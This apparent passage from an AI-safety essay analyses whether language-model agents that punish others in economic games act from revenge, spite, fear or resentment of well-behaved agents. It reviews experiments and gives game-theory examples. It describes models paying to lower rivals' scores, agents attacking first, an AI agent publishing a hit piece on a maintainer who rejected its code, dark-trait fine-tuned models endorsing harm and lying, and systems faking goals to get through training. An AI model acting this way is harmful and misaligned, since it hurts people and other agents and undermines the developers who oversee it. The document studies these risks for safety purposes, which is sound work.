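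The jump in punishment at a 16–14 split counts against spite, because a spiteful observer has no reason to spare someone who divides the points evenly. Observers had also lost nothing and had no punishment to fear, so neither revenge nor pre-emptive retaliation explains their punishment. The models seem to have followed a strict rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

Liu and colleagues argue that something like emotion drives this punishment. Models punished more when they were asked to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. In o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, the pleasantness rating predicted punishment better than unfairness or the price of punishing did. It accounted for over 40% of the total weight in the statistical analysis, compared with 21% in people.

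But asking a model to report its feelings also suggests to it that feelings should matter, and a model that has just reported a very negative number may punish to stay consistent with it. The experiment shows that the request increases punishment, but not that a state like anger causes it.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) includes a comparison more relevant to revenge. In one game, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In the other, it was shown one player taking points from another. In both games, it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

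OpenAI's GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 trials when it was the victim and in 98 of 100 when someone else was. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the numbers were 4 and 59. Two Google models and two DeepSeek models also punished at least as often when they were observers as when they were victims.

Revenge for a model's own losses would produce the opposite pattern. Fear would too, because the partner in the first game could punish at the same moment as the model, but the offender in the second game could not. The comparison is imperfect, though, because taking someone's points is worse than failing to give any. It also provides little evidence about hostility to cooperators, because the models could punish only someone who had behaved badly.

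Models may also punish less when they can reward others instead. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a 15-round game, choosing each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Players in the group with sanctions could spend a token either to give another player one token or to take away three. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward. The models' ratios ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

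A purely spiteful player would never pay to make someone else richer, so these ratios are evidence against general spite. Teo's models could not reward other players, and a prompt that asks only for punishment points may encourage a model to assign some. But the ratios don't show whether the punished players were free riders or cooperators.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts, unlike Teo's, listed the punishment a model had received in recent rounds, so revenge was possible. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' stated reasons into 15 categories. Among models whose cooperation grew over time, 85% of the explanations for sanctions mentioned encouraging cooperation, and 31% mentioned avoiding retaliation. The second figure suggests that expected punishment affects models' choices, although expecting punishment is normally a reason to hold back rather than to strike first. None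 of the 15 categories was for revenge or spite, so the analysis could easily have missed both.

### Giving up points to lower a rival's

Envy experiments come closer to testing spite, because they let a model hurt a rival that has done nothing to it. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight models choose among four ways of giving points to themselves and a rival model. Each model chose once, again after being told whether it was ahead or behind, and a third time after being told which option the rival had supposedly picked.

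The researchers calculated three scores from 0 to 1, one for how many of its own points the model gave up, one for how large a lead it chose, and one for how far it lowered the rival's points. The table shows one set of options and their calculated scores.

| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Own points given up | Lead | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.417 |
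| C | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first score, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues call "self-first", measures the reverse of self-interest. They treat a high value as self-interest, but a model that maximizes its own points chooses A and scores zero.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, giving up one point to cost the rival five. A player might do this because it is spiteful, with a spite weight above 0.2, because it wants to be ahead, or because it minds being behind much more than being ahead. The scores don't show which of these motives a model had. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that Mistral-Small also reliably chose B. They describe it as cooperative but suggest that the other two models' ethical explanations may hide competitiveness. Since all three models made the same choice, the researchers seem to be judging the explanations.

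Option C is more revealing than B because the wish to be ahead can't explain choosing it over B. Both players lose three more points and the lead stays the same. Spite could explain it, but only if the player cares more about the rival's loss than its own. A Qwen 3 model switched from A to C after an aggressive move by the rival, giving up four points to take eight from the rival. Option B would have given it the same lead for the loss of one point. The switch may have been revenge for the rival's move, or just a mistake, since this is a single transcript. In another transcript, a DeepSeek model justified an option that lost it three points by describing a score of −3 against −4 as a lead for the rival.

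Llama-4-Maverick was the most destructive of the eight. With a different set of options, it moved towards choices that cost it points and imposed large penalties on the rival. In that set, the last three options gave the model 4, 2 and −1 points and the rival 1, −2 and −6, so the lead grew from 3 to 4 to 5. A model that valued each point of lead at more than three of its own points would choose the last option without any separate wish to do harm. (The paper describes this set as one where earning more also widens the lead, but in the printed numbers the largest leads go with the lowest earnings.)

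Some of these choices may have been attempts to maximize rank rather than the model's own score. The instructions presented the game as a 100-point evaluation, and the second turn showed the model whether it was winning. If a model infers that its rank will decide the result, lowering the rival's score is a way to win, much like fining a competitor in Pleasant and Barclay's experiment.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models envy questionnaires. Gemini-2.0-Flash gave the clearest hostile answers on one and rated itself the most modestly on another, so the answers are a poor guide to any general disposition.

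### Copying what other agents do

An agent may also fine cooperators, or spare them, because the agents around it do. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows how easily this conformity can be mistaken for a disposition. Chen sorted agents into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, usually two groups of four. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. It then made one-off decisions in which it could also keep points for itself.

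OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked impartial, dividing the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Chen then replaced the real history with an invented one in which each group favored itself, and the model gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other group. When the invented history showed its own group favoring the other group, the model gave the other group 6.7 points more.

The model was mostly copying others. It favored its own group by 5.0 points when shown only the other agents' past choices, and by 0.2 when shown only its own past choices. Its copies stayed fair in the original game because they all started with an even split and so had only even splits to copy.

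All 15 OpenAI models that Chen tested favored the other group after a history in which their own group did so. Claude Opus 5.5 also copied favoritism towards the other group, by 3.2 points, but it favored its own group by only 0.8 points after a history full of such favoritism, so something besides imitation must limit what it copies.

Fines could spread in the same way. If every agent copies the kind of fine it saw in the previous round, a group whose first fine happens to fall on a contributor will look hostile to cooperators, while a group whose first fine falls on a free rider will look committed to fairness, even though the agents in both run the same model. Copying could also produce a correlation between being fined and later fining others that looks like retaliation, because an agent that learns it was fined has also seen an example of fining.

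Copying within the game can't explain the fines in Teo's first round, when there was nothing yet to copy. The models may still have been reproducing patterns from their training text, which could well include descriptions of these experiments.

Chen also found that a group's reaction affects whether agents will spend points on a sanction. After a member of their own group cheated, agents could spend a point to disavow the cheater publicly. In 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% of agents did. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. The offence was the same, so a researcher who saw only one of these conditions would misjudge how readily these models disavow cheaters.

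### Grudges in newer models

Some behaviour in 2026 models looks more like revenge. In another of Chen's scripts, two named members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds. The agent later divided ten points between one of them and an uninvolved member of the other group. Fourteen of 15 models gave the perpetrator almost nothing. The stronger models still did so after 15 further rounds, even when the perpetrators had apologised or returned the points.

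Withholding points is weak evidence of a wish to do harm, because the agent gives up nothing by doing it. An agent that merely considered the perpetrator undeserving or untrustworthy would do the same.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how an earlier round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, let them apologise, and then had them choose again. When one agent had exploited the other and apologised, the victim cooperated 66% of the time in GPT-5.5 pairs and 46% in Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs. When both had defected, nearly all of these agents cooperated afterwards.

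Being exploited therefore seems to matter more than the other agent's defection alone. The victims may have wanted to get even or to avoid a second loss. Defecting also reduced an agent's own penalty whatever the other did, so retaliating required no sacrifice.

Other 2026 experiments include costly punishment but mainly measure its effect on contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that punishment lowered contributions in four of nine models. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most (correlation −0.84), and the two models whose contributions didn't change never punished. But in a run described in *Bias Cascade*, last-round contributions were 56% of the maximum with punishment and zero without it. Where contributions fell, the cause could be fines on cooperators, or free riders who responded to fines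 by giving even less.

None of these studies separates the four motives. Chen varied what agents had seen but didn't let them pay to reduce one another's points, while the experiments with costly fines didn't vary the reasons for imposing them. Adding a costly fine to Chen's scripted histories would be a practical way to combine the two designs, including with the newest models.

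## Which motive should worry a safety researcher most

Spite in the strict sense is probably the worst of the four motives for a powerful AI agent to have, because nothing other agents do will end it, but it may also be the least likely. Revenge is much more common in people, and pre-emptive retaliation can start a fight between agents that both prefer peace.

The table compares the motives on four questions. Nobody appears to have compared AI agents in this way, so the answers are inferences from how each motive works.

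| Motive | Does the harm stop when provocation stops? | Can assurances or transparency remove it? | Does it grow with the agent's power? | Whom does it hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Usually, once the agent has settled its scores | Transparency protects the innocent, but the grudge remains | Yes, because fewer victims can hit back | Whoever the agent blames |
| Pre-emptive retaliation | It needs only a threat, not a provocation | Often, if the agent believes them | It shrinks if power makes the agent safe | Whoever seems likely to attack |
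| Spite | No | No | Yes, because fewer victims can hit back | Anyone, or the closest rival if the agent wants to be ahead |
| Do-gooder derogation | Only if the others behave worse | Hiding comparisons may help | Unclear | The best-behaved agents |

Power matters because the prospect of consequences restrains some people who would otherwise do harm, and an agent that nobody can punish lacks that restraint. *What is malevolence* likewise treats a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being as especially worrying in powerful people. Power could make a fearful agent less likely to strike first, since nobody could hurt it, but weaker agents would have more reason to fear it and might attack while they still could.

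### How spite makes fighting more attractive

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) makes the fullest case for worrying about spite. It argues that a spiteful agent is less averse to conflict, because it values the other side's losses, and finds victory more rewarding, because the loser ends up with less.

Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units. If they fight, they destroy 40 units, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60. A selfish agent expects to get 30 units on average from fighting, so it will accept any share above 30. Two selfish agents can therefore settle on any split between 30–70 and 70–30.

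If both agents now have a spite weight of 0.5, each unit that one holds lowers the other's payoff by half a unit. An even split is then worth 50 − 25 = 25 to each of them, and a fight is worth 30 − 15 = 15. They still prefer the even split, but by 10 units instead of 20. The smallest share either will accept rises from 30 to about 43, so the range of possible settlements shrinks from 40 units to about 13.

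The agents can still find a settlement if they know each other's preferences. Otherwise, one of them may offer 40, which a selfish agent would accept but a spiteful one would reject. Macé and colleagues also trace damaging conflict to this kind of uncertainty, in which agents risk a fight for a better deal without knowing how the other side will bargain. They add that a spiteful agent might create suffering deliberately, and that spite might stop well-intentioned AI systems from forming alliances against hostile ones.

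Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them. Keeping spite out of an AI system might therefore limit the damage even if its developers failed to give it the goals they intended. Fear seems easier to change because it depends on a belief about what others will do, and new evidence can correct that belief.

For this to work, developers would have to predict how training shapes a system's goals. If early habits become lasting goals, developers need to know which habits a training task creates and which of them survive. If the path of training matters little, a less spiteful training objective helps only when the system adopts something like that objective rather than pretending to in order to get through training. Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers can reduce spite in systems whose goals have gone wrong, but they think some of the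 measures take little enough effort to be worth pursuing.

### What the wider definition changes

Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, "at least under some conditions". They explicitly include vengefulness and hostility to a particular group, but exclude punishment that an agent uses only as a means, such as to deter others.

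The phrase about conditions makes the definition broad. An agent is spiteful under it if it wants to hurt whoever fined it or whoever makes it look bad, though Macé and colleagues don't discuss do-gooder derogation. Even a free rider who fines contributors out of anger at an expected fine would qualify. Among the motives in the punishment experiments, striking first purely for self-protection falls outside the definition most clearly.

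The wider definition therefore makes spite look both more dangerous and more likely. Unconditional spite is more dangerous because no change in other agents' conduct can stop it. But Macé and colleagues say that a general wish to seriously harm others is rare in people, while a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. Anyone who combines the severity of unconditional spite with the likelihood of vengefulness will overestimate the danger.

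*Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor's plan at the Center on Long-Term Risk for testing AI systems, lists spite and vengefulness separately. It defines vengefulness as spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it. That belief can be false, so a vengeful agent that guesses badly about who harmed it may hurt many innocent agents, as players did when fines were anonymous.

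### Fear between agents that prefer peace

Fear can cause fighting even when hardly anyone wants to fight. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, model two players who each decide, once and at the same time, whether to attack or hold back. Attacking costs a player c, an amount only that player knows, and brings a gain of μ if the other player holds back. A player who holds back and gets attacked loses d. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. A player who expects an attack with probability p does better by attacking when

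c < μ + p(d − μ).

Let μ be 1 and d be 12, and let each player's cost c be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. Only the 10% of players with costs below 1 would attack someone who was certain to hold back. But if at least 10% will attack, attacking also makes sense for anyone with a cost below 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1. That means at least 21% will attack, which raises the limit to 3.31, and five more steps raise it past 10, the highest possible cost. Everybody therefore attacks, although 90% of players would have held back if they were sure the other player would too.

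Making players less vulnerable stops this spiral. If a player caught unprepared loses 6 instead of 12, the limit settles at 2 and only 20% of players attack.

Talking can help too, even when players can say anything without being bound by it. Baliga and Sjöström show that messages can prevent nearly all attacks if very few players would attack a peaceful opponent. Moderately tough players have a reason to send an aggressive message, because they mainly want to know what the other player will do. Two players who exchange friendly messages can therefore each be fairly confident that the other is peaceful. This fails if many players would attack in any case.

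Spite makes such players more common. Baliga and Sjöström don't consider it, but its effect can be worked out by assuming that each player also enjoys the other's losses at a quarter of their value. Attacking a peaceful opponent, who loses 12, is then worth an extra 3, so the share of players who would attack one rises from 10% to 40%. A little spite could therefore cause many attacks by agents that are only afraid, and make friendly messages less believable. This may be the best reason to give spite priority even if most fights start from fear.

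In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a similar game that lasted up to ten periods and ended as soon as anyone attacked. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. With two agents, 65% of the 80 games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period, when there was nothing to avenge. The share rose to 81.3% with three agents and to 100% when two agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods.

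Some of the models' stated reasons sound like fear. GPT-5, for example, wrote that attacking was guaranteed to avoid the worst payoff. But attacking a peaceful opponent also brought the best payoff, so greed could explain the same choice. The models also differed greatly, and Sonnet never attacked in the basic game.

When agents could send messages, only 42.5% of games ended in an attack. This is weak evidence that assurances work, because 33 of the 34 attacks came in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. The prospect of talking must have already made the agents more peaceful.

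### Feuds and hostility to the well-behaved

Revenge usually ends on its own, but only if each side returns less harm than it received. If both sides return 80% of each injury, an injury of 10 units leads to 50 units of harm in total and the feud dies out. If they return 120%, the tenth reply alone does 62 units of harm. People in Nikiforakis's experiment left most fines unanswered, which would end many feuds early. An AI agent that answered every injury would not end feuds this way, and two such agents could retaliate against each other many times before a person noticed.

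A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify revenge. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used Python charting library, rejected code submitted by an AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his post on The Shamblog, reproduces a file that set the agent's personality, with instructions not to stand down and to push back when necessary, but also not to "be an asshole". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without its operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI.

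The article looks like revenge for the rejection. But Shambaugh also describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it a means to an end. An agent acting out its personality file would need neither motive. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which counts against general spite.

Do-gooder derogation would threaten the agents that developers most want to keep. Suppose several agents work on the same project and one of them reports its own mistakes or refuses to cheat on a test. This makes the others look worse, and a resentful agent might try to discredit the honest one or exclude it from the project. Even a little of this hostility could do a lot of damage if developers relied on agents to report one another's misconduct.

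There is no direct evidence of such resentment in AI systems. The closest is a questionnaire in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues asked models to rate how strongly they would react to being outperformed by another model. Average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a seven-point scale. But the rivals were more capable rather than better behaved, and the questions practically prompted the models to express envy.

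### How training could produce each motive

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might make an AI system spiteful. They link these to vengefulness and a general wish to harm others, but the links to fear, the wish to be ahead of others and do-gooder derogation are inferences.

Spite may be useful as a commitment device, because rivals may give way to an agent they know will fight even at a loss. Training could therefore favour agents that really want to hurt their opponents. This argument fits revenge best, and Macé and colleagues suggest that human vengefulness may have arisen as a deterrent. Suppose rivals take 10 units from any agent they think is harmless, and a vengeful agent spends another 6 on striking back. If a share p of rivals recognise the vengeful agent and leave it alone, it loses 16 × (1 − p) on average. A harmless agent loses 10 every time, so the vengeful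 agent does better only if p is above 37.5%.

Evolutionary theorists study the same trade-off. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains that a preference that directly harms its holder can still spread if it changes how opponents react. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), the outcome depends decisively on how well others can observe those preferences. Training is therefore more likely to produce vengefulness this way if agents can learn about one another's dispositions.

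Selecting agents on relative performance can also reward spite directly. An agent trained to maximise its own score should avoid giving up points to hurt a rival, but one trained to finish first should learn to do so whenever this lowers the rival's score more than its own. This kind of training leads most directly to the wish to be ahead. If developers ranked agents by good conduct, agents could also learn to undermine the best-behaved one, as players did when they competed to be chosen by an observer.

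There is some evidence that behavior learned in a narrow competitive task can carry over to other tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect and also behaved more selfishly in other tasks, such as dividing money. However, the training rewarded the model's own payoff rather than its lead over the opponent, and it made the model more selfish but not spiteful.

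A system can also pick up spite by imitating people. Since people often take revenge and rarely harm others unconditionally, imitation seems most likely to produce vengefulness, though a model could learn human fear and resentment in the same way. Later training may weaken the effect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models before and after the training that adapts them to human preferences. In bargaining and other multi-round strategic games, the earlier versions predicted people's choices better by nearly ten to one. This doesn't show that the later versions are less vengeful.

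The last route is faulty generalisation, in which a system applies a lesson from training in situations it doesn't fit. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to punish a single defection forever. If this threat keeps everybody cooperating during training, no agent ever carries it out, so training never corrects its harshness. After deployment, one misunderstanding could trigger the punishment, and deterrence would turn into something like limitless revenge.

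In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that training on a few hostile answers can affect much more than those answers. They further trained seven language models on answers to personality questionnaires, producing 56 versions, some trained on as few as 36 items. Some versions learned the answers an extremely narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian (manipulative) person would give, and others learned the opposite.

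Models trained on all three dark traits endorsed 44.3% of harmful actions that had no good moral justification, compared with 22.3% for the original models. When the harm served a greater good, they endorsed 71.9%, compared with 49.6% for the originals. They also told more lies that benefited them at someone else's expense, averaging 1.44 out of a possible three, compared with 1.03.

Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the training made the models worse at following instructions. A damaged model that answered at random would endorse half of the harmful actions, which could explain the rise to 44.3% but not the rise to 71.9%. Random answers also can't explain why versions trained on the opposite answers scored lower on the dark traits than the original models.

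Whichever dark trait the researchers trained for, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism. A developer who tolerated some vengefulness as a deterrent might therefore get other hostile traits with it. But Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the models would pay to punish anyone, so their results don't show that spite spreads too.

### Whether an agent needs to retaliate

Agents can exploit another agent that never retaliates. Macé and colleagues accept that AI systems with good goals might be offered worse deals if rivals believed they were less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is, or may already have committed to a strategy. They also expect their proposals to matter mainly for systems whose goals have gone wrong, to which this objection wouldn't apply. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than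 to harm.

Part of this reply conflicts with the argument about commitment devices. Training favours spite as a commitment device only if other agents notice it and give way, and in that case removing spite gives up an advantage. If they don't notice it, training is unlikely to produce spite by this route. Both claims could hold if agents come to know each other well during training but later deal with strangers.

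A better reply is that deterrence doesn't require a wish to hurt anyone. In the standard public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens by giving nothing, so a guaranteed fine of 13 makes free riding unprofitable. If half of all free riders escape punishment, the fine has to be just over 24. An agent can work this out without wanting revenge, and it can stop punishing when there is nobody left to deter. By contrast, many of the men in Crockett and colleagues' experiment paid for punishment that the target would never discover.

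The two may be hard to separate in practice. Taylor distinguishes useful deterrence from "punitiveness", a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately, and asks when training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. Developers could start by checking whether a model's punishments grow with the gain from cheating and the chance of escaping punishment, as deterrence requires, or with the harm the model itself has suffered.

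### When human motives don't fit

Words like "revenge" and "spite" may not describe anything inside an AI system. Teo's models, for example, may have just been scaling the numbers in their prompts. Questionnaires designed for humans are not a reliable guide to a model's motives either. When Ramamoorthy and colleagues gave models a questionnaire about envy at work, the pattern of answers about rising to a challenge had an average correlation of −0.80 with the human pattern. They conclude that models fail to turn envy into self-improvement as people do, but the questionnaire may not measure the same thing in models.

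The labels still help predict what will change an agent's behaviour. If an agent stops attacking once its target can no longer strike, removing threats will probably help, whether or not the agent feels anything like fear. But the argument that spite will last depends on the agent having a spiteful preference to protect. An agent that merely copies the hostility around it has no such preference, and it may stop when the agents around it do.

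A researcher may also object that the harm is the same whatever caused it. Shambaugh makes a similar point about the article attacking him, saying that the agent's exact degree of autonomy doesn't change what the incident means for everyone else. This is right for an immediate response, because requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes anything would have stopped the article under any of the four motives. But limits like this have serious drawbacks, and developers can't learn from them what to change in the next system.

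### Matching the remedy to the motive

Showing a fearful agent that its rival is defenceless should calm it, but the same evidence can make a spiteful agent more likely to attack, because it learns that attacking is safe. Developers should therefore find out how an agent treats harmless targets before they try to reassure it.

The most reliable remedy for pre-emptive retaliation is to reduce what an agent can lose by waiting, through backups, protected resources and the ability to respond after an attack. Honest communication can also help, as long as few agents would attack regardless of what the others said.

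Vengeful agents need accurate records of who did what, so that they don't blame the innocent, and a limit on how much harm they can do in return. During training, developers can filter out examples of people retaliating for no benefit, or tell the people who provide examples not to retaliate this way. They can also let threatened punishments happen in some training games, so that an agent learns the consequences of excessive ones.

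Spite has to be dealt with mainly in training, because nothing other agents say or do afterwards will remove it. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on their own scores instead of their rank, rewarding them for benefiting others, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour so that training can penalise it. They also suggest replacing zero-sum contests with tasks that teach the same skills. This isn't always possible, because some proposed safety methods, such as debates in which each model tries to expose the other's errors, set models against each other. If a system still seems spiteful after training, developers should keep it out of any position where it could do serious harm.

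If agents resent better-behaved agents, developers can judge each agent against a fixed standard and not show it the others' scores. They can also hide which agent reported a problem. This would make revenge harder too, but a vengeful agent that can't identify the reporter may punish whichever agent seems most honest.
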